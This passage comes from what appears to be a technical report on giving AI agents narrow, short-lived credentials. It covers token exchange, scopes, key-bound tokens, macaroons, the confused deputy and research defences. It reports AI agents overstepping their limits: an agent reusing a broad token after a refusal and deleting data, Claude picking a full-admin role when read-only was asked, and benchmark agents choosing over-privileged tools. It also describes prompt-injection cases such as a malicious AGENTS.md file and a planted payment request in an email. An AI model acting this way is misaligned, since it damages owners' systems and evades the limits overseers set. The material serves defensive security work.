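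The advice seems to conflict with the finding that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. It makes sense if, unlike in the experiment, prompts are few, each one states what the action will do, and the reviewer knows the system and will be affected by the result. The studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues suggest that the first two conditions help, though neither tested developers on their own production systems.

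Users also have to arrange this review themselves. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". A developer who wants to approve production changes can switch to manual mode or write a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands, which also applies in auto mode. To write such a rule, she has to know beforehand which commands can change production.

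## Issuing narrow, short-lived credentials, and in whose name

A credential issued for one task lists the few requests the task needs, and the service refuses everything else, so nobody has to predict which commands are dangerous.

### How a task gets its own token

An ordinary API key exists before the agent starts and works for every task. To replace it, a company needs a token service, which issues credentials on request. The process has four steps:

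1. The agent's runtime, meaning the harness or the machine it runs on, proves its identity to the token service.
2. The token service checks a policy to decide whether this runtime may have the access it requests, for this user and this task.
3. The token service issues a token limited to certain operations and resources, one environment and a short period.
4. The agent's commands present the token, and the service that receives them checks every request against those limits.

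The first step seems circular, because the agent needs a credential to ask for a credential. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. They solve it with a starting credential that proves only which program is asking and gives no access to anything else, so it doesn't become a master key.

Cloud platforms can supply this starting credential through workload identity federation, in which one platform accepts another's identification of the running program. When a GitHub build pipeline starts a job, GitHub can give the job a signed statement of which repository it belongs to. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines*, a customer who has configured Google Cloud to trust that repository can let its workflows exchange the statement for short-lived Google credentials. The team then doesn't need to store a permanent deployment key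 with the pipeline.

The policy check in the second step can be a short condition. A sample condition in Google Cloud's documentation admits only callers that hold a particular role in AWS, Amazon's cloud service. In AWS, each role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it. InfoQ's *Eliminating Long-Lived Credentials in GCP with Workload Identity Federation* calls such conditions the critical security gate. GitHub signs statements for every customer's workflows, so a company that checked only the signature would also admit other customers' workflows.

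These checks identify a job or a role, but not who asked for the work or what the task is, so the company's own token service has to supply both. The first step is also weaker on a developer's laptop, where the harness and the agent's commands usually run under the same user account, so a command can often present whatever proof the harness has. Surapani and colleagues list proof of identity outside controlled infrastructure as an open problem.

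### Asking for less than one has

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard format for requesting the new token. The program sends a subject token, which represents the person it is working for. It can also give the address or name of the service where it wants to use the new token, list the scopes it wants, and include an actor token that identifies the program itself. A scope is a short string, such as `logs.read`, whose meaning each service defines. The response contains the new token and usually its lifetime in seconds, and it must list the scopes granted if they differ from those requested. In the standard's main example, the new token lasts one minute.

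The token service should also authenticate the program that sends the request. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for other tokens.

A token request that names several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service, so it can easily include more access than the agent needs. Suppose an agent needs to reset a password in staging and read a log in production. A single request naming both scopes and both environments would also cover resetting the production password. The agent needs a separate token for each environment.

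Scopes are often too coarse as well. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, which doesn't limit who may receive the email or what it may contain. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program describe a particular transaction in more detail, but the service still has to interpret and enforce that description.

A GitHub App is a program registered with GitHub that users or organizations install on their accounts. The app can request an installation token limited to specific permissions and up to 500 specific repositories. The token can't have more access than the installation has, and it expires after an hour.

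When a program takes on a role on AWS, it receives temporary credentials and can attach a session policy, a list of permissions that applies only to those credentials. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* describes a role that may list, read, write and delete the files in a storage folder called `productionapp`. If the session policy leaves out deletion, the temporary credentials cannot delete the files, although the role can.

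Narrowing is optional in both systems. If the program sets no limits, GitHub's token covers everything the app was granted and AWS's credentials carry the role's full permissions. This reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because a developer who forgets a parameter gets the broadest access and sees no error.

AWS also limits a session policy to 2,048 characters. The entry for the files in `productionapp` takes 31 characters, including its quotation marks and comma, so a policy could name at most 66 such folders even if it contained nothing else. That is plenty for one login repair but may be too few for a task that touches many resources.

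### The intersection rule

Three parties limit what a task's token should permit. Let *U* be the set of requests the user may make, *G* the set the company allows the agent to make for anyone, and *T* the set on the task's list. The token should permit only requests that belong to all three:

*E* = *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*

Without *U*, the agent could do things for a user that she isn't allowed to do herself. *G* blocks agents from some actions even when the user is allowed to take them, and *T* removes permissions the task doesn't need.

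GitHub and AWS already apply parts of the rule. When a GitHub App acts for a user, its token has only the permissions that both have, which is *U* ∩ *G*. If the app may write to a repository but the user may only read it, the token can only read. An AWS session has only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow, which is *G* ∩ *T* if the role belongs to the agent. But AWS doesn't limit the session by the policies of whoever requested the role, so a company that also wants to enforce *U* has to do so before making the request.

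The AWS intersection also has an exception for resources that carry their own policies, such as storage folders. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that within one account, either the resource's policy or the user's or role's permissions can allow an action. For some types of caller, the resource's policy can even allow a request that the session policy left out. An explicit deny overrides any permission, so a team that wants to be sure an agent cannot delete something should explicitly deny deletion, not just leave it out of the allowed actions.

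### A staging login, worked through

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to find out why the staging site can't log in to its orders database and fix the login. The shop has three databases (orders, stock and payments), each with a staging and a production copy. Each copy supports five operations: reading the connection log, reading the login settings, resetting the password, querying the data and deleting the database. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 permissions.

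- **The developer has 18.** She has no access to payments. For orders and stock she may do everything in staging (10 permissions) and everything except delete in production (8).
- **The agent's ceiling is 15.** The company lets agents do everything except delete on all three staging databases (12) and read the connection logs in production (3).
- **The task's list has 4.** The agent needs to read the log, read the settings and reset the password of the staging orders database. It would also like to read the production login settings, to compare them.

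The developer and the agent share 10 permissions, and 3 of those are on the task's list, so the token grants 3 of the 30. It doesn't include access to the production settings because the agent's ceiling excludes them, although the developer could read them herself and paste in the relevant line.

The token service issues the token at 14:00. It lasts 15 minutes and names the staging database service as the only place where it is valid. The table shows what happens to some requests that use it:

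| Request | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the staging orders password | 14:05 | Accepted |
| Delete the staging orders database | 14:05 | 403, the token doesn't permit this operation |
| Reset the staging stock password | 14:05 | 403, the token doesn't cover this database |
| Reset the production orders password | 14:05 | 401, the token is for the staging service |
| Reset the staging orders password | 15:00 | 401, the token has expired |

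The developer's own login would have allowed all five.

The fourth refusal depends on the production service checking which service a token names. If both environments accept any token from the same token service, the copied token would reset the password that the live shop uses. A team can test this in a minute by sending a harmless request to production with a staging token.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested how much an agent's permissions can be reduced by setting a fixed ceiling for each department, and how much further by also limiting them to the task. The dataset contains 600 office tasks at an invented company with six departments, and 15 permissions weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Compared with giving an agent all 15, the department ceilings removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions. Adding a model that predicted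 which permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4%.

The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit of the task limit, because it also counts permissions that the model wrongly removed. With the settings Noyan recommends, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, above the 10% limit Noyan had set for practical use. The tasks are also synthetic, and the model was tested on only 100 of them. Even so, the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is large and fits the example above, where the developer and the agent together still left 10 permissions and the task's list cut them to 3.

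### What a short lifetime doesn't limit

A token's expiry stops new requests but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In the example, the agent resets a database password and may learn the new one. If it does, it can keep using the staging database indefinitely after its 15-minute token expires at 14:15. A better design has the database service generate the password and put it straight into the staging site's settings, so the agent never sees it. The same problem arises whenever a token lets its holder create keys or accounts.

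A fixed lifetime also rarely matches the length of the task. If the agent finishes at 14:06, the token still works for nine more minutes. If the repair takes longer than expected, the token expires before it is done, and the runtime must request another. The token service should then check that the task is still open, or the agent could keep renewing its access indefinitely. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for permission that was right at the start of a task and has since become stale or excessive.

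The developer's original broad token is a bigger concern because it normally still works after being exchanged for the agent's narrow one. An agent that can read the broad token can use it after getting a 403, much as PocketOS's agent did after its credential mismatch.

Revoking the developer's token may also leave the agent's token working, unless the company builds a link between them. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tie the two tokens closely together. If the agent's token lasts 15 minutes, it will expire within 15 minutes anyway, but if it lasts a month, somebody would have to find and revoke every derived token.

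### Binding a token to a key

All the tokens described so far could be bearer tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a way to tie a token to one holder.

The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the token service, which binds the new token to it. For each request, the program uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving service checks the signature against the public key bound to the token and refuses the request if the check fails, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

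Binding tokens to a private key would help with leaks such as those of tokens in Claude Code's saved approvals. If a developer publishes a settings file containing a bound token, a stranger who finds it still lacks the key. Binding helps much less against an agent on the developer's own machine. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code running inside the legitimate program can use the signing key, and they treat that threat as one DPoP cannot solve. An agent with a shell can often use the key too, by running the program that has access to it. Had PocketOS's token been bound to a key that only Railway's command-line tool could use, the agent's `curl` request would have failed, but the agent might then have run the command-line tool.

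### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Some agents split their work among sub-agents, which are additional model sessions. A sub-agent that only reads logs shouldn't receive the right to reset passwords. The main agent's runtime could ask the token service for a narrower token for each sub-agent, but some token formats let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. Deriving a weaker credential from a stronger one is called attenuation.

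Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, do this with caveats, which are conditions that a request must meet. The format relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the secret or work back from the code to the secret. The service picks a secret *k* and an identifier, and each new caveat extends a chain:

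*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, first caveat)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, second caveat)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last code. Anyone who holds it can add a third caveat by computing *s*₃ from *s*₂. To remove the second caveat, they would need *s*₁, which isn't in the macaroon. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from *k*, compares the result with the last code and checks that the request meets every caveat.

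In the shop example, the main agent's macaroon might have the caveats "staging orders database only" and "before 14:15". Before starting a sub-agent to read the log, the runtime adds "read the log only" and "before 14:05" to the sub-agent's copy. The sub-agent can narrow this copy further but cannot widen it.

Surapani and colleagues note that caveats work only if the service that checks them can interpret them. A caveat such as "only for repairing the login" would be meaningless to a database service. Narrowing the sub-agent's macaroon also achieves nothing if the sub-agent can read the main agent's macaroon from a shared folder. One advantage of macaroons is that the service can revoke all the derived copies together by rejecting the identifier they share.

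### Acting as the user, as itself, or on the user's behalf

A company must also decide whose name the agent acts in. Anthropic treats this as an open question and suggests that the answer may combine an identity of the agent's own with permissions inherited from the user.

**An agent can act as the user.** Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. The best argument for it is that it uses the access controls the company already has. The agent can never exceed the user's rights, it loses access when she leaves and the company closes her account, and nobody has to maintain a second set of accounts. But the log shows only her name, even for the agent's actions, as with the Slack question that Anthropic's agent posted under a user's name. If the two share a login, stopping the agent can also mean cutting off her access.

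If an agent has its own identity, the log shows that an agent acted, and the company can disable the agent without locking anyone out. The company can also give it fewer rights than any employee has, which is hard to do with a person's account. A separate identity suits an agent that repairs failing builds at night, because no user is present for it to act for. GitHub tells app developers to authenticate as the app if they want its activity attributed to the app instead of a user. However, an agent that serves many people needs enough rights to handle all their requests, and the log may not show who made each request.

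**As itself, on the user's behalf.** Jones and colleagues call this delegation. The token names the user as its subject and the agent in a separate `act` field. The user's own token can list who may act for her in a `may_act` field, which the token service can check before it issues anything. The log can then record both names, and the company can withdraw the agent's access without withdrawing the user's. Anthropic does something like this in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine where the agent's code runs gets a narrower token for each session, which can be revoked separately. The main difficulty is that the standard doesn't require token services to issue tokens with two names, and a service that ignores the `act` field will log only the user.

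Here is how the options compare for the shop's agent:

| Identity | Permissions before the task limit | Name in the log | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | 18 | The user's | Revoke the login that the agent uses, which may be hers too |
| The agent's own | 15 | The agent's | Disable the agent's account |
| The agent's, on the user's behalf | 10 | Both, if the service records them | Revoke the delegated token |

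Applying the task's list reduces the three rows to 4, 3 and 3. For this repair, the choice of identity therefore barely affects what the agent could damage and matters mostly for audit and revocation. An agent that works for one developer should act on her behalf wherever the service supports it, because that gives the agent the fewest rights and produces the fullest log. For unattended jobs, the practical choice is to give the agent its own identity.

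### The confused deputy

If the developer asks for the same repair to the staging payments database, where she has no rights, an agent acting as her or on her behalf gets no permissions. An agent with only its own identity gets three, because its ceiling covers that database, and it would reset the password at the request of someone who isn't allowed to reset it herself.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for somebody who lacks that authority, because it doesn't keep track of whose authority each action should rest on. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The system's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no right to change that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote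 the billing records.

The compiler followed fixed instructions, and the user had to name the file. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that the harmful request may be buried in a document or a tool's output. The developer in the payments case was a legitimate user, but with prompt injection, the agent may use its authority for a stranger who wrote a comment in a bug report.

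Sub-agents make this worse, because the limits on a task can disappear when one agent hands work to another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text asking for a payment. The main agent passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment service accepts the request. The service can verify the caller's identity, but it can't detect that the request originated in an email.

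Preventing this requires narrowing the permissions at each step. If the sub-agent's token had been derived from a read-only one, the payment would have failed. A record of the chain wouldn't have stopped it. The token exchange standard lets a token list every agent that a request has passed through, but services may base access decisions only on the user, the current agent and the token's other main fields.

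The intersection rule prevents the payments-database case because *U* is empty there. It doesn't fully prevent injection, since the user often has the right the attacker wants to exploit. The invoice reader, for example, may well be allowed to make payments. *T* then has to exclude the action, which it does reliably only if the planted text can't influence the task's list. A stricter approach, object capabilities, gives a program no general authority and lets it act only on the specific objects it has been given. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this all the way from the user to the final service.

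### Standards in progress

Existing standards let a token identify an agent and limit its access, but each company still has to decide what the names and limits mean. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for stating the purpose a person approved, so someone has to translate "repair the staging login" by hand into whatever scopes the database service offers.

NIST, the US standards institute, has a project on the identity and authorization of AI agents. Australia's cyber security centre, the ACSC, led six agencies, including America's CISA and Britain's NCSC, in writing guidance on adopting agentic AI. Anthropic refers companies to the NIST project and the ACSC guidance for governance and monitoring, which its own account of containing agents doesn't cover in depth.

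The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has drafts that deal with tokens more directly. Surapani and colleagues describe one on agent authentication and authorization, known as AIMS, which treats an agent as a workload with delegated authority and stresses that services need to know about the user as well as the system making the call. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a narrower problem. The OAuth standards don't define a consistent way to use the existing `act` field across different kinds of token, or to mark whether the actor is a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. The April version of this draft, an individual proposal, expired on 1 November 2026, and a service that supports today's `act` field doesn't have to follow it.

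## Working out which permissions a task needs

The developer already knew that the staging login was broken, so somebody could list the four permissions the repair needed and the token could be narrow. Agents often start with less information and learn what they need while working. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set a request requires, but acknowledges that this set is "often not known in advance".

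### A deployment that fails for an unknown reason

Suppose the online shop tries to release a new version of its website, and the pipeline reports only that the deployment failed. The developer asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. The fault could be in any of eight services: the build pipeline, the store of finished builds, the servers, the firewall, the domain settings, the orders database, the file storage or the link to the payment company. Each service supports three operations (reading its logs and settings, changing them, and deleting the resource), so there are 24 permissions in total.

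The agent reads the logs and settings of all eight. The new servers start but stop within a minute because they can't reach the orders database. A firewall rule lists the addresses that may connect to the database, and it doesn't include the new servers' addresses. Adding them fixes the problem.

The diagnosis took eight reads and no writes. The repair took one write, to the firewall, but nobody could have known which write the agent would need when the developer made the request. If a full disk had caused the failure, the agent would have needed to change a different service.

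Excess privilege is what an agent has been granted but doesn't need. Insufficient privilege is what it needs but hasn't been granted. With *E* again for what the token permits and *N* for what the job needs:

excess = *E* ∖ *N*

insufficient = *N* ∖ *E*

The sign ∖ means "without". Here *N* contains nine permissions, and the company might grant one of these sets:

| Permission set | Granted | Excess | Insufficient |
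|---|---|---|---|
| A release engineer's role, with all operations on all eight services | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| Read access to all eight services | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| A guess from the word "deployment": read and change the pipeline and the servers | 4 | 2 | 7 |

With the role, the agent can finish the job, but it can also delete the orders database. With read access, it can find the cause but can't fix it. The guessed set is the smallest and the least useful, because it includes two changes the task doesn't need and leaves out six of the eight reads. Adding the firewall change to the read-only set after the diagnosis would give the agent every permission it needs and no others, but someone would have to grant that change based on the agent's own diagnosis.

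*N* is also less definite than it looks in the equations. The agent needs the eight reads only because it doesn't know the cause. Someone who did would need only the one write. There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions. The agent could have changed the servers instead of the firewall, by giving the new servers the old addresses, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of whether agents pick tools with more privilege than they need, discards scenarios in which "the privilege contrast is ambiguous". The benchmark's results therefore don't cover choices like the one between the firewall and the servers.

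The agent doesn't need all nine permissions at once, either. It needs permission to change the firewall for perhaps a minute, after it has finished reading. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. A system could approve the firewall change for good reason and still leave the agent able to repeat it next week.

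### Permissions fixed by role

The simplest approach is to give every agent of a certain kind the same set of permissions, called a role. The company has to trust the administrator who defines the role and the services that enforce it. The decision doesn't involve a model, so a misleading document can't widen the role.

The drawback is that identities can end up with more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows. Those figures come from real systems, but mostly ones that people set up for ordinary programs rather than agents.

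Roles rarely lack a permission that a task needs. In Noyan's 600 invented office tasks, only five required a permission outside the department's ceiling. But the earlier comparison showed that those ceilings did not remove most of the risk. For the failed deployment, a read-only role would cover the whole diagnosis and avoid the guesswork. Settings and logs can contain passwords, though, so read access to all eight services still carries risk.

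### Rules on tools and their arguments

A company can restrict both which tools an agent may call and what it passes to them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions. For the shop, a rule might allow a firewall tool to make changes only when the call names the firewall rule for the orders database. The program applies the rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent gets a message explaining the refusal, so it can try something else.

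A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted, and proposes updates as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading messages and posting. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the next policy allows posting only to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

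Let *C*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*C*(*P*′) ⊆ *C*(*P*)

Progent compares the proposed policy *P*′ with the current policy *P* using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. Limiting the Slack recipient passes this test because it allows no new calls, but adding a tool for sending email fails, so somebody has to approve the change. Planted text can cause the model to request wider permissions, but the request still needs approval.

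A company has to trust the checking code, the user's request, the model's first policy and whoever approves expansions. Approval is a weak point if people approve prompts without reading them, though only 6% of updates needed approval in one set of tests.

Those tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for agents that do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy alone, without updates, cut it to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent and the policy writer were both GPT-4o, now an old model. Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The 1.0% is therefore evidence that the model wrote good policies, but it is a poor measure of the protection that approval would add.

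Rules on arguments work less well for a coding agent. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which limits the permissions of Pi, an open-source coding agent with four built-in tools. Three take a file path, which a rule can check exactly. The fourth, `bash`, takes any command as a string. A rule can match a pattern in that string, but the pattern shows little about what a script run by that command will do.

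Ji, Wu and colleagues built SEAgent, which works without identifying the smallest set of permissions a task needs. It labels tools, agents and databases with security attributes and blocks forbidden flows between them, such as text from an untrusted source leading to a sensitive action. No attack succeeded in their tests. But they assume that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to, which excludes the overeager agents described earlier. Progent's two benchmarks also test attacks, so neither set of results shows how often these rules would stop an agent that oversteps on its own.

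### Permissions derived from the task

Noyan uses a separate classifier, which reads only the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each of 15 permissions. A permission is granted if its estimate passes a threshold, and riskier permissions have higher thresholds. Raising the thresholds reduces excess privilege but leaves more tasks without a permission they need.

Noyan compared a small model, trained on 500 of the tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which got six examples in its prompt. On the other 100 tasks, using the same thresholds:

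| Classifier | Tasks with excess privilege | Tasks with insufficient privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

The small model is safer, but Haiku interrupts fewer tasks. One permission, `database_read`, accounted for 34% of the small model's risk-weighted excess at Noyan's recommended thresholds. It covers both harmless and sensitive tables, so even a perfect classifier would have to give a task that needs only one kind access to both. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would help more than improving the classifier.

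The design requires trust in the program that assigns tasks, the service that issues credentials and the classifier. The agent can't change the classifier's decision while it works, but an attacker who can alter the task description can obtain extra permissions from the start. All 600 descriptions were legitimate, so the study doesn't measure that risk. The descriptions also came with a known list of required permissions, which the failed deployment doesn't have.

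MiniScope, a 2025 framework for agents that call tools, works with OAuth scopes. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, it orders scopes by containment, so that a scope for reading and changing files ranks above one for only reading them. Where that leaves several options, it assigns costs and solves an integer program, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. In a typical program of this kind, *x*ₛ is 1 if the system grants scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and *c*ₛ is the scope's cost:

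minimize Σ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ, while covering every call the task needs

For the shop, this method would settle whether to change the firewall or the servers. Whoever sets the costs effectively makes that decision, so the costs have to be trustworthy. The method also needs the list of calls, which an agent doesn't have until it has found the cause.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, in which the user's sentence serves as the authorization. Each service receives the task and independently works out which call to expect. If a user writes "pay my landlord the amount on the March invoice", the payment service could expect a transfer whose recipient is the landlord and whose amount is the invoice total, before anyone has looked up either value. It would refuse any other transfer, and no permission would remain afterwards. The agent no longer decides what the task permits, but every service has to interpret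 ordinary language correctly.

PAuth suits tasks that specify their result. A request such as "Find out why the deployment failed and fix it" doesn't imply any particular firewall change, so if the repair needed one, the firewall service would have to either reject it or interpret the request so broadly that it allowed almost anything.

### Permissions that widen on request

Parkinson and colleagues expect an agent's needs to change during a task. Under their proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. It can request more within limits its owner sets in advance, and each extra permission expires. A ceiling rules out certain operations and combinations altogether. In their main example, one session may not combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something, because an attacker could then steal data by planting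 an instruction in the text.

Leases use up a budget that refills over time. The agent pays for all its extra permissions at the rate

cost per minute = *s* × Σ *hw*

where *w* is a permission's power: 1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor *s* grows as the session approaches the ceiling. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three forbidden properties and 3 when it has two, and the service that issues permissions refuses the third at any price. The agent can look at these costs before choosing a step, and it can hand a permission back early to stop paying.

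In a worked example, a coding agent must repair a failing build in a public repository. The session already contains untrusted text from public bug reports, so reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, finds the fault, and then requests write access. Because this is a repeated request, the combined rate rises to 14 units a minute. The agent returns both permissions six minutes later, for a total of 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

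In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories and holds access to each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget runs out. The ceiling prevents the theft by blocking the request to publish. The budget only limits how much power the agent holds and for how long, and a harmful action can take seconds, as the deletion at PocketOS did. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding irreversible operations outright or requiring approval for each use.

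For the failed deployment, the baseline could be read access to all eight services, and the envelope could allow changes to them but not deletions. The agent could then get permission to change the firewall even if nobody had predicted the need. It could also get permission to change any of the other seven services if it misdiagnosed the fault.

The design treats the agent's model and tools as possibly hostile, and trusts the service that issues permissions and the systems that enforce them. It also assumes that everything the agent can do passes through that service. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption, and one forgotten key in a home directory would violate it. They chose the numbers in both examples to illustrate the model, and they leave open whether agents would respond to the prices.

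### Removing permissions one at a time

You can also find out what a task needs by removing something and checking whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find malicious instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md`, which contain instructions for coding agents working in a repository. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the repository's instructions require the agent to upload an archive to an unknown server first.

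A language model translates the instructions into a list of permissions. Here there are three: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server. Aletheia runs the task once with all of them and then once without each, always from the same starting files, so *n* permissions take *n* + 1 runs. The agent sees the same instructions every time, and only the sandbox changes. Aletheia marks a permission as unnecessary if three conditions hold:

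1. The result passes the tests with the full set of permissions.
2. The result also passes with that permission removed.
3. Removing it really did reduce what the agent could do.

The third condition matters because permissions overlap. If an agent loses permission to read one file but another permission covers the whole folder, it can still read the file, so a successful run doesn't show that the task can be done without that access.

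Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. All the tests used one model, GPT-5.5, and one task, renaming a function. That task needs little beyond the ability to edit and test code, so almost any further request will look unnecessary. A file that legitimately explains how to deploy the project could therefore be flagged.

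The method can show that a task doesn't need a permission, but it can't prove that the task does need one. An agent may fail without the permission because it chose a bad plan or ran out of time. Two permissions can also each seem unnecessary when tested separately, even though the agent needs at least one of them, for instance if they allow two editing tools that do the same job. The result also depends on trustworthy tests, an accurate list of permissions and a sandbox that enforces it.

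This would be hard to apply to the failed deployment. Testing nine permissions would take ten runs from the same starting state, which a team could perhaps arrange on a copy but not on the live shop. An agent that happened to check the firewall first would succeed without the other seven reads, so the test would mark them as unnecessary, although the next failure might be in one of the services those reads cover.

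### Simulated tools and real infrastructure

None of these approaches has published results from agents repairing a live production system. Their tests differ in how much was real:

| Work | What the tests used |
|---|---|
| Progent | Simulated services, including some tests with agent frameworks that developers really use |
| PAuth | AgentDojo's simulated services, and a deployment on several networked machines |
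| Noyan | Written task descriptions with labels, and no running agent |
| Elastic least privilege | A short simulation with chosen numbers |
| Aletheia | A working coding agent in enforced sandboxes, on a small test project |

Benchmarks with simulated tools make permissions look simpler than they are, because each tool usually does one known thing. On a real platform, the owner may not know what a permission includes. Railway project tokens, for example, could reportedly delete volumes but not rename them. A system that picks the right permission by name may still give the agent more access than the name suggests.

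### When a model asks for too much

Most of these designs rely on a model to interpret the task, and models can misread a task or request more access than it requires. In the billing request where Anthropic's classifier had to intervene, someone had asked Claude for read-only access, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Unlike the request to fix the deployment, this one named both the service and the operation. Anthropic doesn't say why Claude chose the role. A narrower one may have been harder to find, or the administrator role may have seemed certain to work.

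This is a single incident, reported by the company that makes the model, so it doesn't show how often models do this, but ToolPrivBench gives some idea. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of the 11 agents tested on its 544 scenarios chose a tool with too much privilege in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have been enough.

Counting permissions would also understate the danger in the billing case. "Assign roles" is a single entry on a list of permissions, but an agent that can assign any role can in effect hand out everything those roles permit. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent may be able to give others access to data it can't access itself. The argument is theoretical, but the billing case fits it well. A rule on arguments would help here, because it could let the agent assign only the billing viewer's role.

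The usual reply to the objection is that something other than the agent should decide its permissions. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests the strictest version of this approach. People review a list of permitted actions and resources for each task, the model can neither write nor extend the list, and the service checks every request against it. With such a list, Claude could still have asked for the administrator role but wouldn't have received it. CapScope lets a model predict the permissions, but it sets the limit for the whole task before any text from the repository can influence the prediction.

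This reply deals with an agent that exceeds its list of permissions, but somebody still has to write the list. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* uses a list written by its researchers and states that it doesn't infer permissions from ordinary language. A company with thousands of varied tasks would need people to write these lists, or a model such as Noyan's classifier, which can make mistakes.

Whoever chooses the permissions before work begins also can't use what the agent finds out. For the failed deployment, the list could include read access to all eight services, but it could cover the firewall change only by including every change that might turn out to be necessary. If the decision waits until after the diagnosis, whoever makes it needs evidence from the logs, and an attacker may be able to write to those logs. Parkinson and colleagues suggest building the approval request from facts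 that the issuing service already holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, and leaving out the agent's own explanation. This protects the approver from a misleading explanation, but those facts don't show whether the firewall caused the failure. The approver still has to check the rule and the servers' addresses or trust the agent's diagnosis.

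## Keeping secrets outside the agent's environment

An agent that can read a token can also copy it into a log, a commit or a message to a stranger, however carefully the token's permissions were chosen. Several designs therefore let an agent use a service without giving it the token.

### Reading, using and sending a secret

An agent *reads* a secret when its commands or tools obtain the value. It *uses* the secret when a service accepts a request because of that secret, and *sends* the secret when the value goes anywhere but the service it was made for.

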